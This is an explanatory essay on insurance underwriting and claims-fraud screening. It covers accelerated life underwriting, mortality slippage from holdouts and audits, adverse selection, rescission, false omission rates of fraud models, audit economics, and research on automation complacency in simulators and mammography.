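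Accelerated underwriting has a clear commercial appeal. In Gen Re's figures, an accelerated decision took 9 business days on average, against 28 for a traditional one. Customers took up 86 per cent of approved applications on the automated path, compared with 63 per cent of those that went through full underwriting. Speed probably explains part of that gap, though applicants on the automated path also tend to be healthier and to receive better prices.

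### Why removing the test changes the answers

A smoker who expects a urine test has little to gain from claiming to be a non-smoker. The laboratory will look for cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, and the insurer will probably discover the lie before issuing the policy. Without a test, the same lie could save the applicant a lot of money. Applicants answer more honestly when they expect a check, which insurers call the sentinel effect.

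The effect can mislead anyone designing a fast path. Insurers usually try one out by taking old applications from full underwriting, hiding the laboratory results, and checking whether the new rules would have reached the same decisions. Morant (2019), in *Thoughts on How an Actuarial Control Cycle can Apply to Accelerated Underwriting*, points out that the people in those files knew they would have to give samples, and so had a reason to be honest. The trial therefore shows how well the rules work on answers from people who expected a test. Once the insurer drops the test, some people will answer differently, and a "no" to the tobacco question will be weaker evidence than it was in the old files, but a model built on those files will still give it the same weight. Morant, an actuary at Munich Re, advises adding an allowance for less honest answers but says its size is very difficult to estimate.

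In the audit data that Seeman and Herzog studied, about 40 per cent of confirmed tobacco users had not disclosed their tobacco use. That group contained more than 1,400 people. People also lied about smoking when insurers tested everyone, so the missing test cannot account for all of the 40 per cent. The study has no comparable figure for full underwriting.

It is also uncertain whether applicants are becoming less honest as word of the fast path spreads. The overall rate of undisclosed tobacco use has risen, but the data has also come to include newer programmes over the same years. Among programmes with several years of results, about as many had a falling rate as a rising one.

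Insurance agents also learn how the fast path works, and they may help fill in the form. The reinsurer SCOR advises insurers to watch for agents who suddenly submit many more accelerated applications, or whose clients often withdraw when the insurer asks for a test. Insurers can see these patterns only by looking across an agent's applications.

### Checking a few applicants in full

Insurers have two main ways of checking the fast path on a random sample. A random holdout is an application that qualified for the fast path but goes through full underwriting before the insurer makes a final offer. In a post-issue audit, an underwriter reads the customer's medical records after the policy has started and works out which class the customer should have had. Some insurers also select suspicious cases to check, which catches more problems per case but cannot show how well the fast path works on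 ordinary applicants.

In 2022, the insurers in Klein and Li's survey held out an average of 4 per cent of eligible applications and audited 6 per cent. In Gen Re's 2025 survey, 59 per cent of companies used random holdouts, and 14 per cent used neither holdouts nor audits. Holdouts are unpopular with customers, who expect a quick decision, and with agents, who may lose the sale. Munich Re's *Random holdouts* argues that insurers should choose holdouts after every rule and model has run, from the applications the system would otherwise have accepted. A sample taken earlier would include applications the system would have referred to an underwriter anyway. The article also criticises some insurers for collecting the results without a process for using them to improve their rules.

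Medical exams and medical records find different problems. A laboratory test can reveal nicotine or high cholesterol, and an examiner can weigh the applicant. Medical records are better at revealing a past diagnosis or a history of drug use. They are less reliable on smoking, because a doctor may never have asked or may have written down what the patient claimed. Some young people have no regular doctor, and SCOR notes that doctors may ignore a request for records.

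Holdouts are also weaker because applicants can walk away. According to Seeman and Herzog, an average of 10 per cent did so in a 2022 survey. Some were probably annoyed by the delay. Others may have known what the test would show, and they can apply to another insurer that might not require one. When such a person leaves, the insurer avoids a bad risk but loses the test result that would have been most useful for evaluating the fast path.

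### From wrong classes to extra deaths

Insurers use these checks to compare the class each person received on the fast path with the class from full underwriting. They then estimate mortality slippage, the extra deaths expected because some people were placed in too good a class.

The following numbers are invented. An insurer holds out 200 applicants whom its fast path would have accepted, 120 as preferred risks and 80 as standard ones. Full underwriting puts them in these classes:

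| Fast-path class | Preferred | Standard | Smoker | Decline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 100 | 16 | 3 | 1 | 120 |
| Standard | 4 | 70 | 4 | 2 | 80 |

The two methods agree on 170 of the 200 applicants, or 85 per cent. The insurer next needs a relative mortality for each class. Suppose it is 1.0 for the standard class, 0.8 for preferred, 2.0 for smokers, and 5.0 for applicants the insurer would have declined.

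On the fast path's own classes, expected mortality is

120 × 0.8 + 80 × 1.0 = 176.

On the classes from full underwriting, it is

104 × 0.8 + 86 × 1.0 + 7 × 2.0 + 3 × 5.0 = 198.2.

Slippage is 198.2 / 176 − 1, or about 12.6 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the assumed mortality of the three people whom the insurer should have declined. If their relative mortality is 3.0 instead of 5.0, slippage falls to about 9 per cent, and at 8.0 it rises to almost 18 per cent. The relative mortality figure is partly a guess, because insurers do not cover declined applicants and so have little experience of how long they live. Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting and mortality slippage in the Canadian life insurance market* warns that results are highly sensitive to this assumption.

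Withdrawals can distort the estimate even more. If those three people had refused the test and dropped out, the insurer would have calculated slippage of about 6 per cent from the remaining 197 and concluded that its fast path was twice as good as it is. The next three such applicants would most likely not be held out, and would get their policies.

Real calculations also give more weight to policies with larger expected claims. The basic comparison is the same.

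### What the insurers found

Seeman and Herzog's study, the largest, covers more than 33,000 people in 30 US programmes who applied from 2013 to 2023. Full underwriting or an audit put 81 per cent of them in the same class as the fast path had. Seeman and Herzog estimate slippage at 12 per cent from random holdouts and 15 per cent from post-issue audits, and conclude that an average programme can expect 10 to 15 per cent.

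The audits agreed with the fast path more often than the holdouts did, 86 per cent of the time against 77, but they produced higher slippage. Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting* explains why. Holdouts find many small errors, often because the applicant was a few kilograms heavier than stated or had raised cholesterol, and these usually move a person by one or two price classes. Audits find fewer errors, but more of them are serious, such as an undisclosed illness or a history of substance abuse that should have led to a refusal. Weight was the most common cause of a wrong class in both. Tobacco came second in the holdouts and fourth in the audits. High blood pressure was also common, with effects ranging from a slightly worse class to a refusal.

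An agreement rate of 81 per cent can therefore make a programme look worse or better than it is. Many of the other 19 per cent are minor mistakes, and a programme with a higher rate can still have more expected deaths if its few mistakes are severe.

Klein and Li's survey supports the same point with different data. In 2022, 71 per cent of people in the average insurer's holdouts belonged in the expected class and 8 per cent in a better one. Only 2 per cent should have been declined or postponed. Klein and Li assumed that this 2 per cent has six times the expected mortality, so it accounts for about 10 of the 17 percentage points of slippage they calculated.

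They estimate slippage of 17 per cent from holdouts and 9 per cent from audits, whereas Munich Re's higher figure came from audits. Only six insurers supplied audit results for that year, so the difference may come from which companies took part. Individual insurers' holdouts implied anything from slightly lower mortality than full underwriting to slippage of 70 per cent.

Later figures are similar. In Gen Re's 2025 survey, 66 per cent of the companies estimated their own slippage at between 6 and 15 per cent. The share of companies with estimates above zero but no higher than 5 per cent fell from 21 per cent in 2024 to 12 per cent. Seeman and Herzog also found slippage rising over time, including in more than half of the programmes whose trend they could determine. They suggest that insurers' improvements may not be keeping up with applicants' growing knowledge of the fast path.

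Slippage was higher for men than for women, for older applicants and for smaller policies. Policy size is the most relevant to unreviewed cases, because insurers tend to demand more data and more human review for large policies. The lower slippage on large policies may be a sign that review works. But people who buy them may also differ in other ways, and Seeman and Herzog do not separate the two explanations.

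These estimates treat the full underwriting decision as correct instead of counting actual deaths. People on the fast path are mostly young and healthy, and few of them have died. One insurer told Klein and Li that it had received one claim in 2019, one in 2020 and six in 2021. Hu, Pickett and Waas (2025), in *Assessing Mortality Impact of Digital Underwriting Evidence*, defend using full underwriting as the standard because insurers have several decades of death records for people in each of the traditional classes. Those records are a good reason to trust the classes on average, but full underwriting can still miss an illness that does not show up in blood or urine. If the fast path misses it too, the two decisions agree and the estimate does not count the error.

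Nearly all of this evidence comes from reinsurers, which take on part of an insurer's risk for part of the premium. Munich Re, Gen Re, SCOR and RGA, where Hu and colleagues work, have data from many insurers that nobody else could easily collect. They also lose money if too many policyholders die early, which gives them a reason not to understate slippage. But they want the business to grow, and they sell advice on running accelerated programmes. Klein and Li, of the consulting firm Milliman, produced their survey for the Society of Actuaries, but it relies on what insurers chose to report.

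This interest matters most when a reinsurer recommends a remedy. Munich Re had underwriters reassess more than 800 files with electronic health records added. With the records, 79 per cent of applications could get an accelerated decision, up from 68 per cent. The records also identified 4 per cent of cases to decline and 8 per cent to refer that would otherwise have received an offer. Munich Re concludes that adding the records might bring mortality back to the level of full underwriting. Hu and colleagues reached a similar view from two insurers' files, although the benefit differed greatly between the two. Morant's objection applies here because the applicants in those files had gone through full underwriting and expected a test. Among applicants who don't expect one, there may be more lies for the records to reveal and more gaps in the records to exploit.

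Insurers may reasonably decide to accept some slippage. Hu and Kocisak (2026), in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, compare it to the cost of a sales promotion, since a faster process brings in more customers. In their example, a 35-year-old man buys a 20-year, $250,000 policy and is placed in the best non-smoker class when he belonged in the standard one. The mistake costs the insurer $69 in today's money, and a laboratory test and an examiner's visit could easily cost more. The result would differ for an older applicant with a larger policy. The comparison with a promotion also works only if the insurer gains sales. If the same people would have bought anyway, Hu and Kocisak advise weighing the extra death claims directly against the savings on tests.

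### Home, motor and business insurance

Home and car insurers rarely have a medical test to drop when they automate applications. They have long priced ordinary policies from a form and a set of tables, often with no human involved except an agent who typed in the answers. Automation changes how much outside data they use and how quickly they can sell a policy. It is also used in business insurance, where an underwriter used to read a description of the firm and might have sent a surveyor.

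Typically, the customer or broker enters an address, a vehicle or a type of business. Software adds data such as flood risk, rebuilding cost and past claims, and a model predicts the cost of future claims. The software then applies referral rules, which send some applications to an underwriter. A house might be referred because of a very high rebuilding cost or three claims in five years, and a business because of a hazardous trade or a factory full of flammable packaging. If no rule applies, the customer gets a price and can buy at once.

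Such rules can only check the data in the system. A driver who parks in the city may give his parents' address in a village. A café may have installed deep-fat fryers since its owner last described the kitchen. If the age of a roof is missing, the software may fill in the neighbourhood average, so a forty-year-old roof could be recorded as fifteen years old and would not trigger a rule that refers roofs over thirty.

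An error that makes an application look safer than it is lowers the price and can also prevent the flag that would send the application to a person. If an error makes the application look riskier, it may go to an underwriter, who can correct the mistake.

Customers' choices then make the problem worse through adverse selection, the tendency of people who cost an insurer more than they pay to be the ones who buy from it. Suppose half the houses in a town have new roofs and will each cost an insurer $800 a year in claims, while the other half have old roofs and will each cost $1,200. An insurer that doesn't know the age of the roofs charges everyone $1,000, which would cover the claims if both groups bought. Then a competitor starts checking roofs in aerial photographs and charges $800 for houses with new roofs and $1,200 for those with old ones. Owners of new roofs move to the competitor,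 and the first insurer loses $200 a year on each customer who stays. Those customers stayed because its price was lower. They haven't lied, and they may not know that their roofs are a problem.

Even errors that cancel out on average cause losses in this way. Suppose a policy will cost $1,000, and three insurers independently estimate that cost and quote their estimates. Each is equally likely to quote $900, $1,000 or $1,100, so each is right on average. The customer takes the lowest quote, which will be $900 in 19 cases out of 27, $1,000 in 7 and $1,100 in only 1. The average price of the policies sold is therefore about $933, and every insurer loses nearly 7 per cent on what it sells. Economists call this the winner's curse, and insurers that understand it add a margin to their prices.

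Human underwriters also misprice risks, but they differ from one another, and one underwriter's mistake affects only that underwriter's cases. An underwriter may also wonder why a broker has sent applications from eleven bakeries in a week, while an automated system can sell policies to all of them overnight. An insurer can look for a similar surge in its sales figures, since a type of customer that suddenly accepts far more quotes than usual may be getting too low a price. Claims would eventually reveal the underpricing, but for rare events such as fires and floods that can take years.

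In life insurance, an applicant who refuses a test at one insurer can try the next, so companies that never hold anyone out for testing may attract people whom other insurers have deterred. Munich Re's Canadian article describes a related risk in programmes where applicants can choose full underwriting if they expect it to get them a better price. The healthiest applicants have a reason to volunteer for the tests, which leaves a less healthy group on the fast path.

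Insurers often handle large business risks differently. At Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where several insurers commonly share one risk, a lead underwriter negotiates the price and conditions, and other insurers then take a share on the same terms. Some of those followers now use algorithms to decide which shares to accept, so they depend on the lead underwriter's judgement of the risk rather than that of their own underwriters. If the leader overlooked something, an algorithm that accepts a share because a respected leader is on the policy will repeat the mistake.

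### Who pays when the mistake comes to light

When an insurer sells a policy too cheaply, it bears the cost at first, but it can pass that cost on if it expects such mistakes. In Gen Re's survey, 42 per cent of insurers priced slippage using several factors, 38 per cent used a single factor, and 21 per cent did not price it at all. When an insurer adds slippage to the premium, honest customers pay for the applicants who concealed something. If it uses a single factor, women also help pay for the higher slippage among men.

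Some customers pay too much because the fast path put them in a worse risk class than it should have. Munich Re names credit-based scores and body weight among the top reasons. Random holdouts found such cases nine times as often as audits did, partly because insurers usually design audits to look for misrepresentation. An insurer that relies on audits will therefore rarely learn that it is overcharging someone, and the customer has no way of knowing what full underwriting would have offered.

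The most serious consequence for a customer is rescission, in which the insurer cancels the policy as if it had never existed and normally returns the premiums. In the United States, a life insurer can usually rescind a policy during its first two years, known as the contestable period, if the applicant misstated something that would have changed the insurer's decision. MIB offers a service that alerts an insurer when another company reports new information about the same person during that period. All 24 insurers in Klein and Li's survey would rescind an accelerated policy for a material misstatement, and 20 would also rescind for a material omission. Of the 15 that carried out audits, 5 would always rescind if the audit showed that they should have declined the applicant, and 10 would do so in some circumstances. Rescission may be uncommon, as one insurer reported about one every few years.

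The timing of the check matters because someone who loses a policy after an audit can still look for other cover, although it may be expensive or hard to find. If the insurer first checks the application after the person has died, it is too late to replace the policy. Suppose a woman paid $30 a month for $500,000 of cover and died after eighteen months. If the insurer rescinds the policy, her family gets back the $540 she paid in premiums instead of the $500,000.

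Critics call this practice post-claims underwriting. The insurer saves the cost of a review when it sells the policy, and carries one out only for the few customers whose families claim early. By then it has a strong financial reason to find a mistake, and the person who could explain the answer is dead. Insurers can reply, fairly, that they priced the policy on the answers they were given, and that paying out when applicants lied would raise premiums for everyone else. That argument is strongest when the applicant hid a cancer diagnosis, and weaker when the applicant misunderstood a question that an underwriter would have cleared up in a phone call. It is weaker still if the insurer already had a prescription record that contradicted the answer and issued the policy without anyone reading the record.

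Klein and Li's data do not establish whether families of fast-path customers are worse off, because the figures are averages of company averages and some companies had only one or two claims. In 2021, insurers on average denied 16 per cent of claims on accelerated policies as contestable, compared with 4 per cent on fully underwritten ones. Part of this gap arises because accelerated policies are newer, so a much larger share of their claims fall within the first two years, when claims are contestable. Counting only contestable claims, the averages imply that insurers denied about 28 per cent on the fast path and 20 per cent after full underwriting. The same calculation for 2019 and 2020 gives lower denial rates for the fast path than for full underwriting.

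Insurers can also rescind home, motor and business policies, though the remedy for a wrong answer can be partial. Under the United Kingdom's Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012, a customer who took reasonable care keeps full cover even if an answer was wrong. If the customer was careless and the insurer would have charged more, the insurer can reduce the payout in proportion to the missing premium. A driver who paid £600 for a policy that should have cost £800 would receive three quarters of a £20,000 claim, or £15,000. If the misstatement was deliberate or reckless, the insurer can refuse the whole claim.

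## How much a missing flag tells the insurer

A life insurer that puts a random sample of fast-path applicants through full underwriting can count how many it should have refused. An insurer can estimate the share of unflagged claims that are bad (the false omission rate) from the fraud rate, the capture rate and the share of claims the model flags.

### From the fraud rate to the false omission rate

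Call the fraud rate p, the capture rate R and the share flagged f. The model misses a fraction 1 − R of the frauds, so p × (1 − R) of all claims are both fraudulent and unflagged. Unflagged claims make up 1 − f of the total. Therefore

false omission rate = p × (1 − R) / (1 − f).

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims, of which 2 per cent are fraudulent. Its model flags 4 per cent of all claims and catches 60 per cent of the fraudulent ones, slightly less than the share of known laundering cases that Fremtind's best model caught.

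| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |
| Honest | 2,800 | 95,200 | 98,000 |
| Total | 4,000 | 96,000 | 100,000 |

The false omission rate is 800 / 96,000, or 0.83 per cent. An adjuster who treats a missing flag as clearance will be right more than 99 times in 100. But the unflagged claims include 40 per cent of all the fraud.

The 99 per cent figure is high mostly because fraud is rare. If the insurer chose its 4,000 claims at random, 98 per cent of the rest would still be honest. Even if the model flagged 4,000 honest claims and missed every fraud, an adjuster who trusted a missing flag would be right almost 98 times in 100. Comparing the chance of fraud before and after the model scores the claim is more informative. In this example, a missing flag lowers that chance from 2 per cent to 0.83 per cent, a reduction of a little more than half.

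Schiller (2003), in *The Impact of Insurance Fraud Detection Systems*, derives the same quantity from Bayes' rule, using the share of honest claims that the system flags. His formula is easiest to use with odds, the chance that a claim is fraudulent divided by the chance that it is honest:

odds after no flag = odds before × (1 − R) / (1 − share of honest claims flagged).

Here the model flags 2.9 per cent of honest claims, so a missing flag multiplies the odds of fraud by about 0.41. If the model works equally well on a type of claim where 10 per cent are fraudulent, an unflagged claim of that type has a 4.4 per cent chance of being fraudulent. An insurer that relies on the overall figure of 0.83 per cent would badly underestimate that risk.

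The inputs are also uncertain, because an insurer knows only about the fraud that someone found. If the unflagged claims contained another 2,000 frauds that nobody discovered, the insurer's records would look the same, but the real capture rate would be 30 per cent and the real false omission rate 2.9 per cent.

### When a second look pays for itself

Reviewing an unflagged claim pays for itself if

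false omission rate × reviewer's chance of detection × amount saved > cost of review.

Suppose a quick review costs $50 and a reviewer recognises 30 per cent of the frauds. At a false omission rate of 0.83 per cent, reviewers find one fraud in about every 400 reviews. Those 400 reviews cost $20,000, so they pay for themselves only if catching that fraud saves the insurer more than $20,000.

Reviewing all 96,000 unflagged claims would cost $4.8 million and find 240 frauds. If catching each fraud saved $3,000, the insurer would save $720,000, for a net loss of about $4.1 million.

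Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner reach a similar rule in *Insurance Claims Fraud*, using a model where an audit always detects fraud and the insurer pays nothing on a claim found to be fraudulent. The insurer should audit as many claims as customers will tolerate if the probability of fraud exceeds the cost of an audit divided by the expected inflated claim. Otherwise it should audit as few as possible. In their main example, an audit costs 10 per cent of the average loss and cheats inflate their claims by 20 per cent, so the cut-off is 0.1 / 1.2, or about 8 per cent.

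Catching a fraudulent claim can save much less than the full claim, because many cheats had a real accident and exaggerate the damage. Müller and colleagues cite a study of car injury claims in which the average payment was $9,559 for claims with signs of fraud or exaggeration and $7,872 for the rest. If a review saves only the $1,687 difference, its expected value at the rates above is about $4. Even if the insurer could refuse the whole claim, the expected value would be only about $24.

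This is a good argument for value limits, which send every claim above a set amount to a person even if the model has not flagged it. The $20,000 limit applies only to the figures in this example. If 2 per cent of large unflagged claims were fraudulent and reviewers caught half of them, a $50 review would pay for itself on claims above $5,000.

Müller and colleagues warn that auditing only claims above a value limit becomes very ineffective if policyholders or repair shops learn the limit. A garage that knows the limit is $5,000 can avoid an audit by writing an estimate for $4,900.

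Random checks can make large false claims less attractive even if the insurer doesn't check them all. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study programmes such as social benefits, where payments depend on what people report about their own circumstances. In a near-optimal policy, the agency audits nobody below a certain payment and audits at random above it, at rates that keep a liar's expected gain about the same whatever the payment. Suppose the penalty is twice the payment and the agency accepts that a liar can expect to gain $2,000. It then audits 25 per cent of requests for $4,000 and 45 per cent of requests for $20,000. People entitled to less than $2,000 still have a reason to lie. These audit rates are far higher than most claims departments could afford, partly because the model's agency has no fraud score to direct its checks.

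The break-even formula also counts only the insurer's money. A reviewer might find a duplicate invoice, a saving that the fraud figures leave out. But if the reviewer finds that a driver is owed another $600, the formula counts that as a loss on top of the $50 cost of the review. An insurer that cares about paying correctly has to count the driver's $600 as a benefit.

### The case for leaving unflagged claims alone

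*Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) makes the strongest argument for not investigating unflagged claims. In its model, a policyholder who has had no accident can invent one and claim for it. Policyholders differ in how much cheating troubles them, which the model treats as a private moral cost. They cheat if the expected gain outweighs that cost, so fewer cheat when the chance of detection rises.

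Each claim has a pattern of warning signs, such as a late report or a falsified document. The insurer knows how often each pattern occurs among fraudulent claims and among honest ones. It ranks the patterns by the ratio of these two frequencies, so a pattern that is ten times as common in fraudulent claims as in honest ones ranks above a pattern that is twice as common. An investigation always reveals whether the claim is fraudulent. The insurer chooses how often to investigate claims with each pattern so as to minimise the combined cost of investigations and undetected fraud.

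The best policy is to investigate every claim above a certain threshold of suspicion and pay the rest. An insurer that investigates some claims with few warning signs while paying others with many could move investigations from the less suspicious to the more suspicious until a fraudster faced the same overall chance of detection as before. Fraudsters would behave as they did, but the insurer would investigate fewer honest claims and save money. It could repeat this until it investigated no claims below the threshold. The same reasoning applies if the insurer has a fixed budget for investigations.

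Dionne and colleagues applied the model to car theft and collision claims at a large European insurer. They found 13 useful warning signs, each either present or absent, which gives 8,192 possible patterns. They estimated that 8 per cent of claims were fraudulent. The average payment was €1,284 and an investigation cost €280.

Under the cheapest screening policy, the insurer investigates 9.2 per cent of claims. It catches 67 per cent of the fraudulent claims and sends 4 per cent of the honest ones to the SIU, and 58 per cent of the investigations find fraud. For about 500,000 claims, the total cost falls from €642 million without investigations to €621 million. The €21 million saved is 41 per cent of what fraud had been costing.

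A third of the fraudulent claims still pass without a flag. The published figures imply that about 2.9 per cent of unflagged claims are fraudulent (the false omission rate). Investigating an unflagged claim would therefore cost €280 and recover about €38 on average. Investigating all of them would cost about €127 million and stop €17 million of fraud.

These figures are a strong reason not to send unflagged claims to the SIU, but a much weaker reason to remove people from ordinary claims handling, because some of the warning signs come from people. An expert's alert carries the most weight. Other signs include a customer who is reluctant to provide original documents, changes the claim or presses for a quick settlement. If an insurer pays claims straight from an app, a claim may score below the threshold because the insurer removed the person who would have reported these signs and raised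 its score.

### What the argument assumes

The insurer in the model knows how often each pattern occurs in fraudulent and honest claims. Dionne and colleagues had only 1,802 usable files and 8,192 possible patterns, so they could not measure most of the frequencies directly. They calculated them by treating the warning signs as independent within each group, which seems reasonable because the correlations in their data were very small.

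Their choice of files is a bigger concern. Of 857 claims that handlers had referred to the SIU, 673 involved established or suspected fraud. The researchers also drew about 1,000 claims that the insurer had not suspected, and 55 of these contained some indication of fraud. They understandably left the 55 out of the regression, since an indication is not proof, but these files are the study's best evidence about the fraud that handlers miss. The 67 per cent capture rate therefore applies only to the kind of fraud the insurer already suspected. If the true capture rate were 50 per cent, the false omission rate would be about 4.3 per cent.

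The basic model also assumes that fraudsters cannot control the warning signs. In practice, they can avoid some signs by reporting promptly and describing the accident clearly. Dionne and colleagues show that a threshold can remain the best policy if some fraudsters hide signs, as long as the signs still occur more often in fraud. Suppose a sign appears in 30 per cent of fraudulent claims and 5 per cent of honest ones. If half of the fraudsters who would show it can hide it, it appears in 15 per cent of fraudulent claims and is still useful evidence. But the insurer will see it in half as many frauds, so more of them will pass, and the threshold can catch little fraud even when it is the best available policy.

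The least realistic assumption is that investigations are perfect. If the SIU could prove only 70 per cent of the frauds it investigated, the probability of fraud at which an investigation pays for itself would rise from 22 to 31 per cent. Fewer investigations would be worthwhile, so the case for investigating unflagged claims would be no stronger, and the estimated savings would be smaller. The data also count suspected fraud as fraud, so some of the claims that the policy stops as fraudulent may be honest.

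### Deterrence and random checks

The calibration counts only what investigations recover. It leaves out deterrence, which can justify investigations that lose money. For claims with an 18 per cent chance of fraud, investigating 1,000 at €280 each costs €280,000 and stops about €231,000 in payments. The policy would still pay for itself if it discouraged about 38 other false claims that the insurer would have paid.

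Dionne and colleagues prove that, when suspicion rises in small steps from one pattern to the next, the best threshold for investigating is below the point where an investigation pays for itself. An insurer may find it hard to keep to this policy. By the time a claim arrives, the customer has already decided whether to cheat, so a manager judged on this year's recoveries will want to skip the unprofitable investigations. The researchers therefore advise against running the SIU as a profit centre. They also oppose paying investigators the same bonus for every fraud, because they would then concentrate on the customer groups where fraud is easiest to find.

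Schiller studies insurers that cannot commit themselves to such a policy, and customers who cheat whenever it pays. The insurer can leave all unflagged claims alone only if the model's capture rate is high enough to make cheating unprofitable. For a customer who cares only about the average gain, the necessary rate is

payment / (payment + penalty).

To deter a false claim of $5,000 when the penalty is $5,000, the model must catch at least half of the frauds. If it catches 60 per cent, the penalty can be as low as $3,333. With a lower penalty, cheating pays even when the insurer investigates every flagged claim, so the insurer must also check some unflagged ones. If the insurer only refuses the false claim, the model must catch every fraud, which no real model does. However, Schiller assumes customers who are less scrupulous than most people, and the moral costs in Dionne and colleagues'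 model reduce how much an insurer needs to check.

Economists had found that random audits work better than a fixed rule before Dionne and colleagues argued for a threshold, a result *Preliminary Investigations for Better Monitoring* (2018) attributes to Mookherjee and Png (1989). If an insurer always checked a claim, nobody would gain by lying, and the insurer could check slightly less often without encouraging anyone to cheat. Dionne and colleagues reconcile this result with their threshold by pointing out that the fixed rule is random for the customer, who does not know which warning signs the insurer will see.

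That stops being true if customers or garages learn which claims always pass. Random checks on unflagged claims would probably restore only a little of the risk of getting caught. Suppose the insurer reviews 1 per cent of them and recognises 30 per cent of the frauds it reviews. Someone who knows how to avoid a flag then has a 0.3 per cent chance of being caught. For a $5,000 claim with a $5,000 penalty, the checks reduce the expected gain by $30. The checks may deter people more if they overestimate the risk or hear that the insurer caught a neighbour.

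An insurer can also use checks to learn about a garage or doctor it will deal with again. In *Preliminary Investigations for Better Monitoring*, the insurer does not know which providers are dishonest, and an audit improves its guess. Suppose honest garages submit invalid claims 5 per cent of the time and dishonest ones 50 per cent, while an audit costs a fifth of the claim. If the insurer cares only about the current claim, it should audit garages that have at least a 33 per cent chance of being dishonest. If it expects one more claim from each garage and values that claim as much as the current one, the threshold falls to about 26 per cent. Some of the extra audits lose money on the current claim but improve the decision on the next.

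More checking harms honest customers through delays and sometimes false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model this for institutions such as lenders that score applicants and verify some of their answers. A would-be cheat responds only to the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, so an institution can deter cheating equally well with frequent checks and mild penalties or with rare checks and severe ones. If it does not bear the harm of false accusations, it prefers rare checks and severe penalties, whereas a planner who counts that harm prefers frequent checks and mild penalties. The best amount of checking for everyone together is just enough to deter cheating. They also find that some cheating can remain under the best policy, so an insurer that still finds fraud among its unflagged claims has not necessarily set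 its threshold badly.

### What a yes-or-no flag hides

An average false omission rate can hide large differences in fraud risk between unflagged claims. These differences can be estimated from the published calibration. The last column below gives the claim size at which a €280 investigation would pay for itself, assuming that it always finds the truth and that fraud is equally common at every claim size.

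| Claim | Chance of fraud | Investigation pays above |
|---|---|---|
| All 13 warning signs checked and absent | 0.7% | €42,000 |
| Average unflagged claim | 2.9% | €9,500 |
| No warning signs checked | 8% | €3,500 |
| Just under the threshold | about 22% | €1,300 |

A claim just under the threshold is about thirty times as likely to be fraudulent as one with no warning signs, although the model flags neither. Paying both without an investigation is reasonable if they are of average size. If each is for €5,000, it is not reasonable, because the expected loss is about €34 on the claim with no warning signs and almost €1,100 on the one near the threshold. An insurer that uses one probability threshold for claims of every size will miss this difference in expected loss, and would do better to rank claims by the probability of fraud multiplied by the amount claimed.

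The threshold can also vary with the customer. Dionne and colleagues estimated a fraud rate of 10 per cent for one group of customers without damage cover and about 6 per cent for customers with neither of the two risk characteristics they studied. Under the best investigation policy, the insurer would investigate 16 per cent of claims from the first group and 6 per cent from the second. The same warning signs could therefore lead to an investigation for one customer and no flag for another.

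If missing data prevents the insurer from checking any of the 13 warning signs, its best estimate of the chance of fraud is the overall rate of 8 per cent. That is below the 22 per cent threshold, so the claim passes without a flag. It is still about twelve times as likely to be fraudulent as a claim that the insurer checked for all 13 signs and found clean.

Software can make this worse by recording an unchecked sign as absent. A claim that nobody has examined then gets the lowest possible score, with an estimated 0.7 per cent chance of fraud. Showing the adjuster the score would not reveal the mistake unless the adjuster also knew which signs the insurer had checked.

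## How judgement passes from the person to the model

An adjuster who handles unflagged claims soon learns that nearly all of them are fine. In the earlier example, 0.83 per cent of unflagged claims are fraudulent, so an adjuster who settles 20 a day receives a fraudulent one about every six working days. If she recognises 30 per cent of frauds, she finds roughly one a month, and all her other checks find nothing.

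Checking starts to feel like wasted time, so she does less of it. She might stop phoning garages about ordinary-looking estimates, and later open only some of the photos. She can't tell from a month without a find that she is checking too little, because even if she checked every claim as carefully as before, she would by chance find nothing in more than one month out of three.

At first she uses the missing flag only to decide which claims need less attention. Later she treats it as a reason to approve claims she has doubts about. If the date on a receipt looks odd, for example, she assumes the system would have flagged a false receipt and approves the claim, although the model may never have read the receipt.

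Psychologists call this decline in attention automation complacency. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not point it out. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong alert or instruction. No study seems to have followed claims staff through the whole sequence, but experiments with other groups have tested parts of it.

### Students in a flight simulator

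*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, gives fuller figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point, they had to press a button. Half of them had an aid that announced these events and identified which button to press. These students knew that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

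The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events. Students who had the aid responded to an average of 59 per cent of those six, while students without it responded to 97 per cent. Both groups had the same gauges in front of them, and general inattention cannot explain the gap.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7 for those without it. Their gains on the many events that the aid handled correctly outweighed the events they missed and the wrong instructions they followed. They also underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. People can apparently rely on a system even when they know it is imperfect and believe it is worse than it is.

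The students were earning course credit, and using the joystick took most of their attention for over an hour, whereas an adjuster can pause over a file. The result is good evidence that an aid can cause omission errors, but the effect could be much larger or smaller in an office.

### Mammograms without marks

Reading mammograms (breast X-rays) is similar to reviewing claims, since doctors check one case at a time for a problem that most cases do not have. Computer-aided detection software marks areas of the image that may be abnormal. A mammogram without marks is much like an unflagged claim, except that a doctor always looks at it.

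*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) followed up a British trial in which the software had made no significant difference to readers' average performance. The trial included only about 16 cancers that the software had missed, too few to show how readers coped with its mistakes. The researchers therefore assembled 60 new cases, 30 of them with cancer. The software had left 9 of these cancers unmarked and had marked only the wrong place on another 11.

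Twenty professional readers judged the cases with the software's output. They recalled only 52 per cent of the patients with cancer for further tests, a rate so low that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to judge the same cases without the software. The table gives the share of correct decisions.

| Type of case | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
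| Cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
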